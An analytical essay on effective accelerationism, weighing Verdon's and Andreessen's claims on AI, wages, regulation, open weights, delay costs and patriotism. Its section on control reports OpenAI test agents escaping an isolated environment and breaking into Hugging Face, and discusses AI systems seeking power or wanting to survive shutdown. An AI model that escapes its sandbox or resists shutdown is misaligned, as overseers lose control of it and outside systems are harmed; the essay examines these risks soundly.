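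The evidence on pollution is mixed. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that many kinds of air and water pollution get worse as poor countries grow and then improve, usually before income reaches $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. American emissions of six common air pollutants have fallen by nearly 80 per cent since 1970, while the economy has roughly quadrupled. Wealth and technology made the clean-up affordable, but companies did much of it because the Clean Air Act required them to. Grossman and Krueger warned that the improvement is not automatic, and thought it came largely from the stricter rules that people demand as they get richer.

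Andreessen's main environmental statistic is that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago, "even without nuclear power". The comparison is roughly right, though the United States gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from nuclear plants. But the climate responds to total emissions, which have more than doubled over the century because the population has tripled. He also cites the Aral Sea, which Soviet planners drained to irrigate cotton. The planners were pursuing growth, so the disaster is better evidence against unaccountable planning than against slow growth.

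His energy target poses a thermodynamic problem, though the rest of his argument doesn't rely on thermodynamics. He wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each, and nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Eight billion people using 9,000 kilowatts each would release about 72,000 terawatts, more than half as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun. That would make the planet uninhabitable even if the energy came from carbon-free fission or fusion, unless most of the activity moved into space.

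### Who gains from technology?

Andreessen argues that markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker adds to output. Technology raises productivity, so it raises wages, and he says "300 years of history" prove it. But technology can raise *average* output per worker without raising what an extra worker adds. Suppose ten people in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels a day, and an eleventh would add 80. The owner then installs robots, and two people ship 2,000. Average output per worker has risen from 100 parcels to 1,000, but a third person might add nothing.

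Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson develop this objection in *Power and Progress* (2023). They call the belief that higher productivity automatically lifts wages the "productivity bandwagon". They argue that wages keep up when new technology creates new tasks for people and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Otherwise the gains go mainly to owners. Britain's early factories are one of their main examples. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages caught up later, when railways and engineering created new kinds of work and when unions and a wider vote gave workers more say. Acemoglu and Johnson think American companies have tilted too far towards automation since about 1980. They want governments and workers to steer technology towards tools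 that make people more useful, rather than to have less of it.

Accelerationists can reply that wages did catch up. British workers in 1900 lived far better than workers in 1800, and slower mechanisation seems unlikely to have got them there sooner. Andreessen adds that lower prices are as good as higher pay for everyone who buys the product, so wages alone understate the gains. Anyone who steers technology also has to guess which inventions will help workers, and Hayek thought planners lacked that kind of knowledge. Faster, Please's *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* calls it "cartoonish" to accuse Andreessen of blind faith in markets, since he says he expects improvement, not utopia.

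These replies work well against anyone who wants to slow all technology down, but less well against Acemoglu and Johnson, because governments already influence the direction of technology through taxes and research grants. The British pause also lasted about sixty years, longer than most people's working lives.

Andreessen claims that comparative advantage guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is David Ricardo's principle that even a producer who is worse at everything has something to sell, because the better producer's time is limited. Suppose an AI system draws ten diagrams an hour, a person draws one, and the system's lead is even larger at every other task. A customer will pay the person up to a tenth of what an hour of the system costs. If that hour costs $50, the person can earn $5 an hour, but if competition among AI companies lowers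 the price to $1, the person can earn only ten cents. The person still has work, but Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee that the pay covers the cost of living. Cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper, but food and housing need land, and AI can't create much more of it.

### AI and the American economy in 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single figure to establish a trend. It was 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 per cent in the fourth, according to Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

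Companies are spending heavily on AI. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) reported an earlier estimate that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter. But much of the equipment comes from abroad. If an American company imports a $100 chip, investment rises by $100, net exports fall by $100, and GDP stays the same. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that the effects of AI-related investment and AI-related imports on third-quarter growth roughly cancelled out.

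Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the boom in data centres. Spending on them had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 point of that went on imported equipment, and the construction boom by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Adding the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6 per cent. Furman cautions that this is one model. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Slok's is a contribution to the growth rate and Furman's is a difference in the size of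 the economy.

All of these figures measure spending on AI, whereas Andreessen's argument depends on what people can produce with it. The best available measure of this is productivity, or output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that productivity was 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown at 2.3 per cent a year, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. Carollo and colleagues find that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the same study finds that its effect on productivity still looks small.

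Workers have received little of the recent gain. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent over the year, less than a third as much as productivity. Part of that gap arises because statisticians use consumer prices to adjust pay for inflation and different prices to adjust output. The share of business output that goes to pay and benefits fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. On a broader measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of national income.

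That is the pattern Acemoglu and Johnson warn about, but AI cannot have caused most of it, because most of the fall came long before ChatGPT. Labour's share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to the chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall to blame on weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income, as International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) notes.

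It is too early to settle the argument with these numbers. GDP includes a data centre as soon as a company builds it, years before anyone knows whether it was worth building, and leaves out most of the value of anything people use for free. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and businesses could take as long to adapt to AI or do it much faster. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr says that much depends on whether AI companies go on competing. If they do, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity, with gains widely shared", as the internet did. If a few companies win, the gains could go mostly to their owners, and Nordhaus's 2 per cent would be a poor estimate of the share they keep.

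## What does the movement want done about AI?

Accelerationists want AI companies to keep building without a pause, and they want governments to hold off on intervening until someone has been harmed. They also want powerful AI in many hands, mainly through open-weight models. The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* offers only general guidance, which is to let the free market find uses for a new technology and to avoid suppressing the variance that adaptation depends on. Verdon has since supplied most of the detail in interviews.

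On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Verdon responded to four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent AI researchers. The paper called for independent auditors inside AI laboratories, a third of AI research budgets to be spent on safety, compulsory precautions once a model shows dangerous abilities, and liability for harms that companies could have foreseen. Verdon agreed with the liability proposal. He said that whoever deploys an AI system should be responsible for what it does, and that customers who fear lawsuits will then refuse to buy unreliable products. He expected auditing firms to appear without a law, because buyers will want proof of quality. He called the one-third figure arbitrary and did not address the compulsory precautions.

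By 2026 he accepted that some regulation might be right one day. But he told Manifold that nobody had yet proposed any with the right scope, and that "no regulation is best" until people work out how the technology works. That is an odd condition, since the people who ask for a pause also think nobody understands the technology, and they want time to find out how it works.

He wants to extend the First Amendment of the American constitution to "synthetic speech", so that no central authority could dictate what AI systems may tell people. He also wants a Second Amendment for computing power, so that no government could ban ordinary people from owning AI chips. As the founder of a chip company, he would gain from that right. He had discussed it in December 2024 in Reason's podcast episode *Guillaume Verdon*. The episode's introduction describes his company's aim as AGI that stays "beyond the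 control of a single corporation or government". Eventually he wants everyone to own a personal AI that learns from them and answers to them.

Andreessen's programme is similar, though he argues for it as an investor. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that large AI companies and startups should both build as fast as they can, that open-source AI should spread freely, and that governments should not protect the large companies from competition.

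Verdon exaggerates on purpose in his posts. He told Manifold that "Beff Jezos" was an "instrumental character", and that he took the position furthest from the prevailing one to pull opinion towards the middle. His interviews are a better guide to what he wants than his slogans.

### The gap and the singleton

Verdon thinks the greatest danger from AI is a large gap in power. A company or country far ahead of the rest could model how everyone else thinks, predict what they will do and steer them. In the extreme case it would be a singleton, meaning an AI, or a power controlling AI, with no effective rival.

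He thinks safety rules lead there. Large companies help write the rules, smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, and the survivors grow close to the state. Concentrated power then attracts people who want power for its own sake, so the good character of whoever built it gives little protection. He told Manifold that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is probably a good person who could lose his company to someone worse. He also pointed to Anthropic's clash with the Trump administration in 2026, in which he says the company lost control of its own model. If every major country ended up with its own singleton, he expects they would go to war with each other.

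Part of this is right. A safety test that costs $5 million would take half the budget of a startup with $10 million, but only 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, though, so that the rule applies mainly to the large companies that Verdon fears.

If the gap is the danger, slowing the leader is one of the most direct ways to narrow it. Faster progress can widen it. Suppose two companies start level, and one doubles its AI's abilities every five months while the other takes six. After five years the faster company has doubled twelve times and the slower one ten, so its AI is four times as capable. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leader's doublings should get quicker. Verdon told Fridman that he expects "one big exponential" and no sudden takeoff, but the gap between two exponentials with slightly different rates still grows.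 He relies on open models to keep the followers close behind.

Open weights help with this less than they seem to. Even when compressed to four bits each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most users of such a model will rent it from somebody with a data centre. Verdon knows that hardware is a bottleneck, and he named for Fridman three companies that each dominate a stage of the supply chain: Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing, and ASML in the machines that print the circuits.

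Wide distribution also carries a risk that grows with the number of holders. Suppose a model could help someone start an epidemic, and each holder has a one in 100,000 chance per year of using it that way. With 10,000 holders, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent a year. With a million holders, it is close to certain. Verdon answers that better AI in everyone's hands will strengthen the defences too, and that attack and defence have always been a "cat and mouse game". That argument works fairly well for software, where a repair can reach millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes much longer to reach millions of people.

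Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to be very dangerous, shares much of Verdon's fear. He told Luisa Rodriguez on a podcast that if a few companies each run a million copies of their best systems, about ten minds will decide almost everything. But he added that nobody would be choosing those minds' values, because nobody has solved the alignment problem of making an AI system reliably have the goals its makers intend. Spreading the copies around would not solve it. If a million people download the same model, every copy has the same flaws, so there is much less variance than one would expect from the number of owners.

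### How many lives does a delay cost?

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder has some basis, since about 60 million people die every year and AI may well save some of them. Fortune questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown in medicine. Hardly anyone is, and slowdown proposals, including those from 2026, mostly concern the most powerful new systems. But the next general-purpose model might find the next drug. Fortune also asked about the lives AI could end, and that risk can be expressed in numbers.

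Suppose that a year's delay means AI fails to prevent a tenth of one year's deaths, so 6 million people die whom it would have saved. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and 6 million is 0.07 per cent of them. For people now alive, then, the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What a year's delay costs people now alive | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
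|---|---|
| 1 per cent of a year's deaths | 0.007 points |
| 10 per cent of a year's deaths | 0.07 points |
| The same 10 per cent, counted in years of life (10 years lost per death, 40 per person in an extinction) | 0.02 points |
| All of a year's deaths, if AI would have ended ageing | 0.7 points |

Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. If the risk is 10 per cent and a year of safety research removes a twentieth of it, the delay lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. That is seven times the reduction needed in the 10 per cent case, but too little if AI is about to end ageing. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, the same research lowers it by 0.005 points, and the delay isn't worth it even in the top row. If the risk is below 0.07 per cent, no amount of research could justify a year's delay in the 10 per cent case. Most of the disagreement between accelerationists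 and their opponents about delay is therefore about how large the risk is and how fast research can shrink it, and calling delay "murder" addresses neither question.

The most careful argument for haste comes from Nick Bostrom, whom bayeslord once cast as an advocate of world government. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching lengthens the average life whenever

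(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

That result is less alarming than it looks, because nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. He treats the yearly chance of death as a constant m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. It follows from his equations that a short wait lengthens expected life only if the risk of catastrophe, p, falls each year by more than

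m₀(1 − p) − m₁

At a starting risk of 10 per cent, the threshold is 0.025 × 0.9 − 0.0007, or about 2.2 percentage points a year, so researchers would have to remove roughly a fifth of the risk annually. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is about 1.2 points a year.

These thresholds are probably too high for short delays. A constant chance of 1 in 40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, whereas the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 0.75 per cent a year. With the real death rate, the threshold at 10 per cent risk drops from 2.2 points to about 0.6. (For a delay of several decades his figure is closer to the truth, because the people now alive would grow old.)

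Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist, and he notes that his earlier work found that very long delays can be worthwhile once future generations count. Verdon can't easily borrow this calculation, because he says his aim is to make civilisation last as long as possible. By that standard, even a small cut in the chance that civilisation ends matters far more than a lost year.

Accelerationists can't adopt all of Bostrom's conclusion, either. By "swift to harbor, slow to berth", he means that developers should move quickly until they have AGI, then be ready to pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers can test the real system. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But a commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*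 expected people to quote its surgery metaphor and forget how many moral and practical problems the model leaves out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguing for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

It also matters who chooses the launch date, because two people of different ages could both do the sums correctly and want different dates. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble more. Bostrom likewise finds that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

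### Does fear bring about what it fears?

Verdon extends hyperstition, or self-fulfilling belief, to AI risk. He told Manifold that people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely. Researchers who study dangerous viruses may let one escape, and a company that worries about cyberattacks may train a model to be good at them. He adds that people worried about AGI described it so vividly that businessmen saw it as a product and hired them to build it.

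He has a point about the history. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the dangers of AI as a reason for starting their companies, and both companies have sped up AI progress. In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested a more literal version of his claim, that language models might learn to behave like rogue AI from stories about it in their training data. Researchers can test this, and if it is true, developers can filter such stories out of the training data.

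Dwelling on a danger doesn't always make it more likely, though. Fear of losing the ozone layer led to a 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible. Verdon also dwells on dangers himself. When Hsu asked him to describe a future in which his opponents win, he said he almost didn't want to think about it, in case it gave them ideas, and then described a world government with a singleton AI in some detail. By his own argument, his warnings about singletons make that future more likely.

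### Will markets select for safe AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that evolution among AI systems will favour AIs over people. When Lex Fridman raised this argument on his podcast, Verdon replied that people select which AIs survive. He said companies run the models that customers find useful and switch off the rest, much as people turned wolves into dogs.

This is probably true of qualities that buyers can see and care about, since people soon stop paying for an assistant that deletes their files. But a criminal who buys a hacking tool wants it to hack, and the victims have no say in the sale. Buyers may also prefer a model that flatters them to one that corrects them. And the comparison with dogs depends on humans continuing to do the selecting, which they would no longer be doing if AI systems started to decide which other AI systems a company buys and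 runs.

Liability, which Verdon supports, would make companies pay for some harm to outsiders, but only up to what they own. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only 1 per cent of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Open weights make liability harder to enforce, since the person who misuses a downloaded model may be anonymous, penniless or in another country. Insurance requirements would help in ordinary cases, but insurers couldn't cover extinction.

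### Would control require a world government?

On Manifold, Hsu set out the case against controlling AI, and Verdon agreed. Hsu argued that if one country, say Singapore, stays outside the rules and keeps building, it wins, so the rules must cover the whole world and some authority must enforce them. Whoever runs that authority can then control everyone else. Verdon added that the authority would have to watch "every person in a basement" and ban whole branches of knowledge, and said he would rather die than live under it.

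The argument is strongest against a permanent ban. If methods keep improving, dangerous models will need less and less computing power, and an authority enforcing the ban might eventually have to search people's homes. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. He also fears that governments would exempt their militaries, that work would move to less scrupulous countries, and that a pause presented as temporary would never end.

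A limited agreement needs much less. Training one of the most powerful models today takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips, and those chips come through the companies that Verdon named as points of failure. If one party could capture that supply chain, a few governments could monitor it together. Bostrom describes an agreement in which the United States and China, about equally advanced, both suspend their large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

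Verdon says that both countries would cheat because AI is too useful to give up. He also detests the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he says only destroy. He is right that the temptation to cheat is greater with AI, but negotiators have dealt with distrustful rivals before. The philosopher Toby Ord told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that during nuclear disarmament the two sides worked out that they could cut hardware in half with a giant circular saw, in view of the other side's spy planes. Such methods took years to devise, and nobody has yet found one as good for AI, where a copied file is much easier to hide than a bomber. That is a reason to doubt that inspections would work perfectly, but it doesn't show that they would need a world government.

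Mike Brock, a former technology executive, objects to the movement's whole approach on political grounds. His Techdirt article, *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, argues that people who call progress inevitable deny everyone else a choice about it. Brock overreaches when he calls the movement fascist, and the three sentences he presents as quotations from Andreessen's manifesto do not appear in it. But his main point holds without either. A country can decide to build AI quickly, and its voters can change their minds later. If Verdon is right that nobody has the power to stop progress, their votes cannot change the outcome.

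### Will the machines stay under control?

Andreessen responds to warnings about extinction by arguing that AI has no wishes. As Wladawsky-Berger (2023) summarises his view, AI is not alive, so it is no more likely to decide to kill you than your toaster is. But an AI system can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program does when it sacrifices a knight to win. AI can also do things a toaster cannot. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

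Safety researchers worry about how developers train AI systems. Training rewards a model for behaviour that scores well, and developers can't yet read its goals directly. A model that has learned a slightly different goal from the one intended may still score well until it has enough power for the difference to matter. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them even without malice. This doesn't make catastrophe certain, but it does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a car.

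Verdon's answer is more cautious than Andreessen's. He told Manifold that today's models have little interest in surviving because they start up with some notes, work briefly and shut down, like the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories. But he concedes that developers could build machines that want to last. He says people who threaten to unplug such machines or bomb their data centres would provoke the war they fear. He wants a "symbiotic" relationship in which neither side is a parasite. This comes close to accepting the safety researchers' premise that a machine which wants to survive could come into conflict with us, and then asking people to be less threatening. He doesn't say why a machine much more capable than people would need the partnership.

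### What should happen to humans?

The founders say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they value life and intelligence whether they run on cells or silicon. The *Notes* contrast this with transhumanism, the project of using technology to improve human beings, and Jezos describes himself there as a post-humanist. The *Notes* argue that consciousness will have to move to other hardware to reach the stars, because most of the universe's free energy lies far from Earth and bodies are poorly suited to space travel. They compare insisting on the human form to insisting that the sun goes round the Earth.

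The text doesn't say that e/acc wants people dead, though critics often read it that way. Verdon's interviews suggest otherwise. He told Manifold that people can stay as they are, change their own biology, perhaps with AI's help, or merge with machines through wearable devices and implants. He expects those who stay as they are to die out slowly. He thinks all of these paths will be taken, alongside the development of purely artificial minds, and says he is "at peace" with that. He admires the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and would happily upload his own. When Fridman asked whether AI would replace humans, Verdon said that people would most likely augment themselves.

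Still, someone who doesn't care whether intelligence is biological or artificial has one less reason to object if things go badly. If machines replaced people and kept capturing more energy, Verdon would regret any suffering, but the outcome would count as a success by his measure of progress.

The founders write that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning clever machines with no inner experience, because evolution will put these at a disadvantage against conscious ones. They give no evidence for this, and chess programs already beat every human player even though hardly anyone thinks they feel anything. If the founders are wrong, the consciousness they want to spread could die out while energy use keeps rising.

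Andreessen, by contrast, wants machines to serve a much larger humanity, and he never suggests that they might take its place. He says that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and that people will always be "masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He thinks the planet has too few people and would like 50 billion or more.

Andreessen's version could win voters over far more easily than Verdon's, but it depends more heavily on solving the control problem. If machines slip out of human control, Verdon can still say that civilisation goes on, while Andreessen would have lost everything he promised. Yet Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign against technology and life, even though most researchers in that field are trying to keep people in charge of their machines.

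### Buterin's defensive alternative

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered a middle position he called d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm, and he fears a single power controlling AI as much as Verdon does. But he thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that outcompetes humans, and he doesn't trust markets to choose a safe direction.

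So he would speed up some technologies more than others, favouring those that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He suggests fighting disease with better air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and early detection of new viruses. He also wants more secure software and hardware, and tools that help people check claims in public debate without a censor. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so have helped it stay free and decentralised.

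Buterin's list fixes the weakest part of Verdon's case for spreading AI widely. If a million people can each use a model to design a virus, a million more copies of the model offer little protection, but clean indoor air protects everyone, whoever the attacker is. Andreessen also wrote in his June 2023 essay that governments and companies should use AI for defence, so an accelerationist could accept most of Buterin's list without giving up much.

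AI itself is hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, and a model that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a worse virus. Better filters also do nothing about a machine pursuing its own goals. Someone has to decide which projects count as defensive, and Verdon would ask who chooses that person.

Buterin went further in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He proposed making AI developers and users legally liable and, if that proved too weak, building a "soft pause" into industrial AI chips. The chips would need fresh signatures every week from several international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so that nobody could exempt a favoured company or country. Buterin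 intended this rule to prevent a singleton, but the scheme would still put computing power under central control, which Verdon's Second Amendment for AI would forbid.

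## Does the doctrine leave room for loyalty to a country?

If only some countries slow AI down, an accelerationist who lives in one of them may have to choose between loyalty to the country and faster AI. A pause like Buterin's, which would stop every country's chips at once, would avoid that conflict. Neither the founders nor Andreessen has said outright whether country or speed should come first, so the answer has to come from what they have written about states, America and why growth matters.

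### Serving a country and being loyal to it

People can serve a country's national interest, meaning whatever makes its people secure, prosperous and self-governing, without being loyal to it. Wernher von Braun led the design of the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany and later of the rocket that took Americans to the moon. That rocket would have been worth no more to the United States if a lifelong patriot had designed it. Devoted patriots can also give their country terrible advice. So even good evidence that a policy helps America is weak evidence of its promoters' loyalties.

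A person's loyalty to a country is instrumental if they support the country only because, and only while, it serves some further goal. It is non-derivative if they support the country because it is their own, and would still do so if another country served their other goals better. In *Is Patriotism A Virtue?*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1984) drew nearly the same distinction between patriots and people who support their nation only because it champions some great ideal. He recalls that in the First World War the sociologist Max Weber wanted people to support Germany for the sake of *Kultur*, while Émile Durkheim wanted them to support France for the sake of civilisation. Anyone in the world could act on such reasons, but MacIntyre says that only the French can be patriotic about France.

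Patriots in MacIntyre's sense still care what their country is like. But they admire its achievements partly because they are its own, so they wouldn't switch their loyalty to a country that had achieved more. They also don't have to support the government. MacIntyre puts only the nation itself beyond question, as a "project" that links a people's past to its future. He counts Adam von Trott, whom the Nazis executed after the 1944 plot to kill Hitler, as a patriot. He also concedes that this kind of patriotism is a permanent moral danger, because it can require people to work for a national cause that is bad for mankind.

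The philosopher Stephen Nathanson defends a milder version of patriotism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), he defines patriotism as special affection for one's country, identification with it, special concern for its well-being and willingness to sacrifice for it. But his "moderate" patriots fight only in just wars and withdraw their support if the country falls below certain standards.

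Nathanson's moderate patriots would give up their loyalty if their country became bad enough, but they don't hold it merely as a means to something else. If a moderate patriot rates their own country's government seven out of ten and would give up on the country below four, they have no reason to switch when another country rises from six to eight. Someone who only wants to back the best government would switch at once. The philosopher Simon Keller uses a similar test. If people were loyal to their country simply for its virtues, he argues, they would transfer their loyalty as soon as a neighbour had more of them.

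### Meta-organisms and network states

The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* groups states with corporations as meta-organisms that compete for resources. It never mentions America or discusses what citizens owe their state. The only government it alludes to is China's, in a remark that even a "CCP-style panopticon" would not let planners steer a society well.

In a side note at the end, the founders say they are particularly excited by network states. The idea comes from Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former partner at a16z. His book *The Network State* describes an online community that gradually turns itself into a country. A founder and people who share a moral cause meet online, adopt a cryptocurrency and agree to a "social smart contract", a set of rules that members accept by signing up. They then pool their money to buy land in many places and publish a running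 count of their members, income and property on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is hard to falsify. If the numbers are large enough, they ask existing governments to recognise them as a state.

Srinivasan contrasts this with the nation state, which starts from a map and assigns each patch of land to one government. His system starts from people, who can each join one or more networks. His full definition includes "a sense of national consciousness", so he doesn't object to loyalty, but he wants people to choose what they are loyal to. Joining would not by itself require anyone to renounce America, and most members would presumably still live under the laws of some ordinary country.

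The founders like the idea because it would create competition. They imagine an "archipelago of network states" that try out different systems of government and compete for members and capital, until a few good models win. This competition works only if people leave badly run states for better ones. Anyone who stays because they are attached to their state slows the selection down.

But loyalty is useful even in a contest like this. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave a failing organisation, which then loses its best critics. Loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to repair it. MacIntyre similarly argues that a state needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first judging, by some neutral standard, whether its cause is right. If states compete like organisms,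 those whose citizens leave whenever they get a better offer should tend to lose. So accelerationists have their own reason to want loyal citizens, although this gives the Chinese just as much reason to be loyal to China.

### "America and her allies"

Andreessen writes much more warmly about America than the founders do, but he begins with the whole world. He calls technology "universalist" because race, religion and national origin are irrelevant to it, and says that "a virtual United Nations of talent" builds it. Two paragraphs later he writes that "America and her allies should be strong and not weak".

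The two passages are compatible, because one is about who creates technology and the other is about which countries should be strong. For example, refugees and other foreigners did much of the physics behind the American atomic bomb. Andreessen's universalism also doesn't extend to world government, since his list of enemies includes the "Universal and Homogeneous State", the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's name for the single global order that he thought would end history.

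Andreessen also explains why someone who cares about the whole world should want America to be strong. If liberal democracies are technologically weak, he says, they lose to autocratic rivals, "making everyone worse off". "Everyone" includes Brazilians and Kenyans, who could therefore want a strong America for the same reason he does. This makes the passages consistent, but it also means the argument is not patriotic by MacIntyre's test. A Dane could have written the same paragraph, since most of it is about liberal democracies in general, with America as the leading example.

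Andreessen may still have patriotic feelings. People who argue in public usually give reasons that strangers can share, even when their own loyalty doesn't depend on those reasons. MacIntyre's test also excludes much ordinary American rhetoric, as well as Andreessen's. MacIntyre applied it to politicians who said that the United States deserved allegiance because it championed freedom against communism. In his view, Americans have confused love of a particular country with commitment to universal principles since at least the late nineteenth century, when schools taught immigrants that the two were the same.

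The two passages do conflict over secrecy. Andreessen calls technology "the ultimate open society", to which anyone with a cheap laptop can contribute. That includes people in rival countries. A country that shares everything it discovers can stay ahead only by discovering things faster than others can copy them. Andreessen doesn't say whether openness or American strength should give way if the United States can't do that.

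### Your country slows down and its rival speeds up

Hsu put a version of the hard case to Verdon on Manifold. He imagined one region slowing AI down while another is "letting this thing rip", and predicted that the fast region would dominate and the cautious one would become irrelevant. Verdon, who had just said that those who don't accelerate get "faded out", went along with this. But neither of them said which region was home or which one he would want to win, and people can expect their own side to lose and still support it.

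Later in the session, John Greer, one of the makers of the documentary they were recording for, asked Verdon whether he would want China to keep going or to pause as well if America paused its most advanced AI work. Verdon replied that China would cheat on any deal to pause, and never said which outcome he would prefer.

Verdon's principles give opposite answers about whether China should keep going if America has stopped and will not restart. If what matters is how fast civilisation grows, China should continue, because two pauses would slow growth more than one. But Verdon also thinks that a large gap in AI power is the greatest danger, so he should want China to stop too. He told Greer that the most moral and stable arrangement is one where no party is far more capable than another, which suggests that the gap worries him more than the lost time. That is a reasonable way to think about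 the balance of power, but someone who followed it would help America if it fell behind and China if America got too far ahead, which isn't loyalty to either country.

Even an accelerationist who cares only about speed may do better to stay at home. Verdon advises young engineers to choose, from the options actually open to them, the one that does most to raise civilisation up the Kardashev scale. An American who moves to the fast country adds one worker to a place that already has plenty, but she may speed things up far more by staying and helping to end the pause. An American patriot who thought the pause was a mistake would do the same, so the two would act differently only if the campaign failed. The patriot would then stay and try again. The accelerationist would have no reason to, and if the two countries went to war, she would have a reason to hope that her own lost.

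#### If the rival is centrally planned

Suppose next that the fast country's government centrally plans its AI industry. The founders expect an adaptive society to outperform a static one on "sufficiently long timescales", so they have grounds to doubt that the country will keep its lead. Experts have overrated planning before. In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson thought the Soviet economy might overtake America's as early as 1984. But "sufficiently long" is indefinite, and a rival with very powerful AI might not need to stay ahead for long.

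Verdon doesn't seem to have a place for a rival country that is both centralised and fast, since he told Hsu that the choice is between deceleration with centralised control and acceleration with decentralised discovery. He can't choose between the two countries just by opposing central control either, because a government that orders its companies to pause is also exercising a good deal of it. But he fears a singleton, and a planned economy could put all its AI under one authority more easily than a market economy could. He therefore has a strong reason to want the paused country to resume development before the rival gets too far ahead. That reason doesn't depend on loyalty to his own country, since he would have it even if he lived in Brazil.

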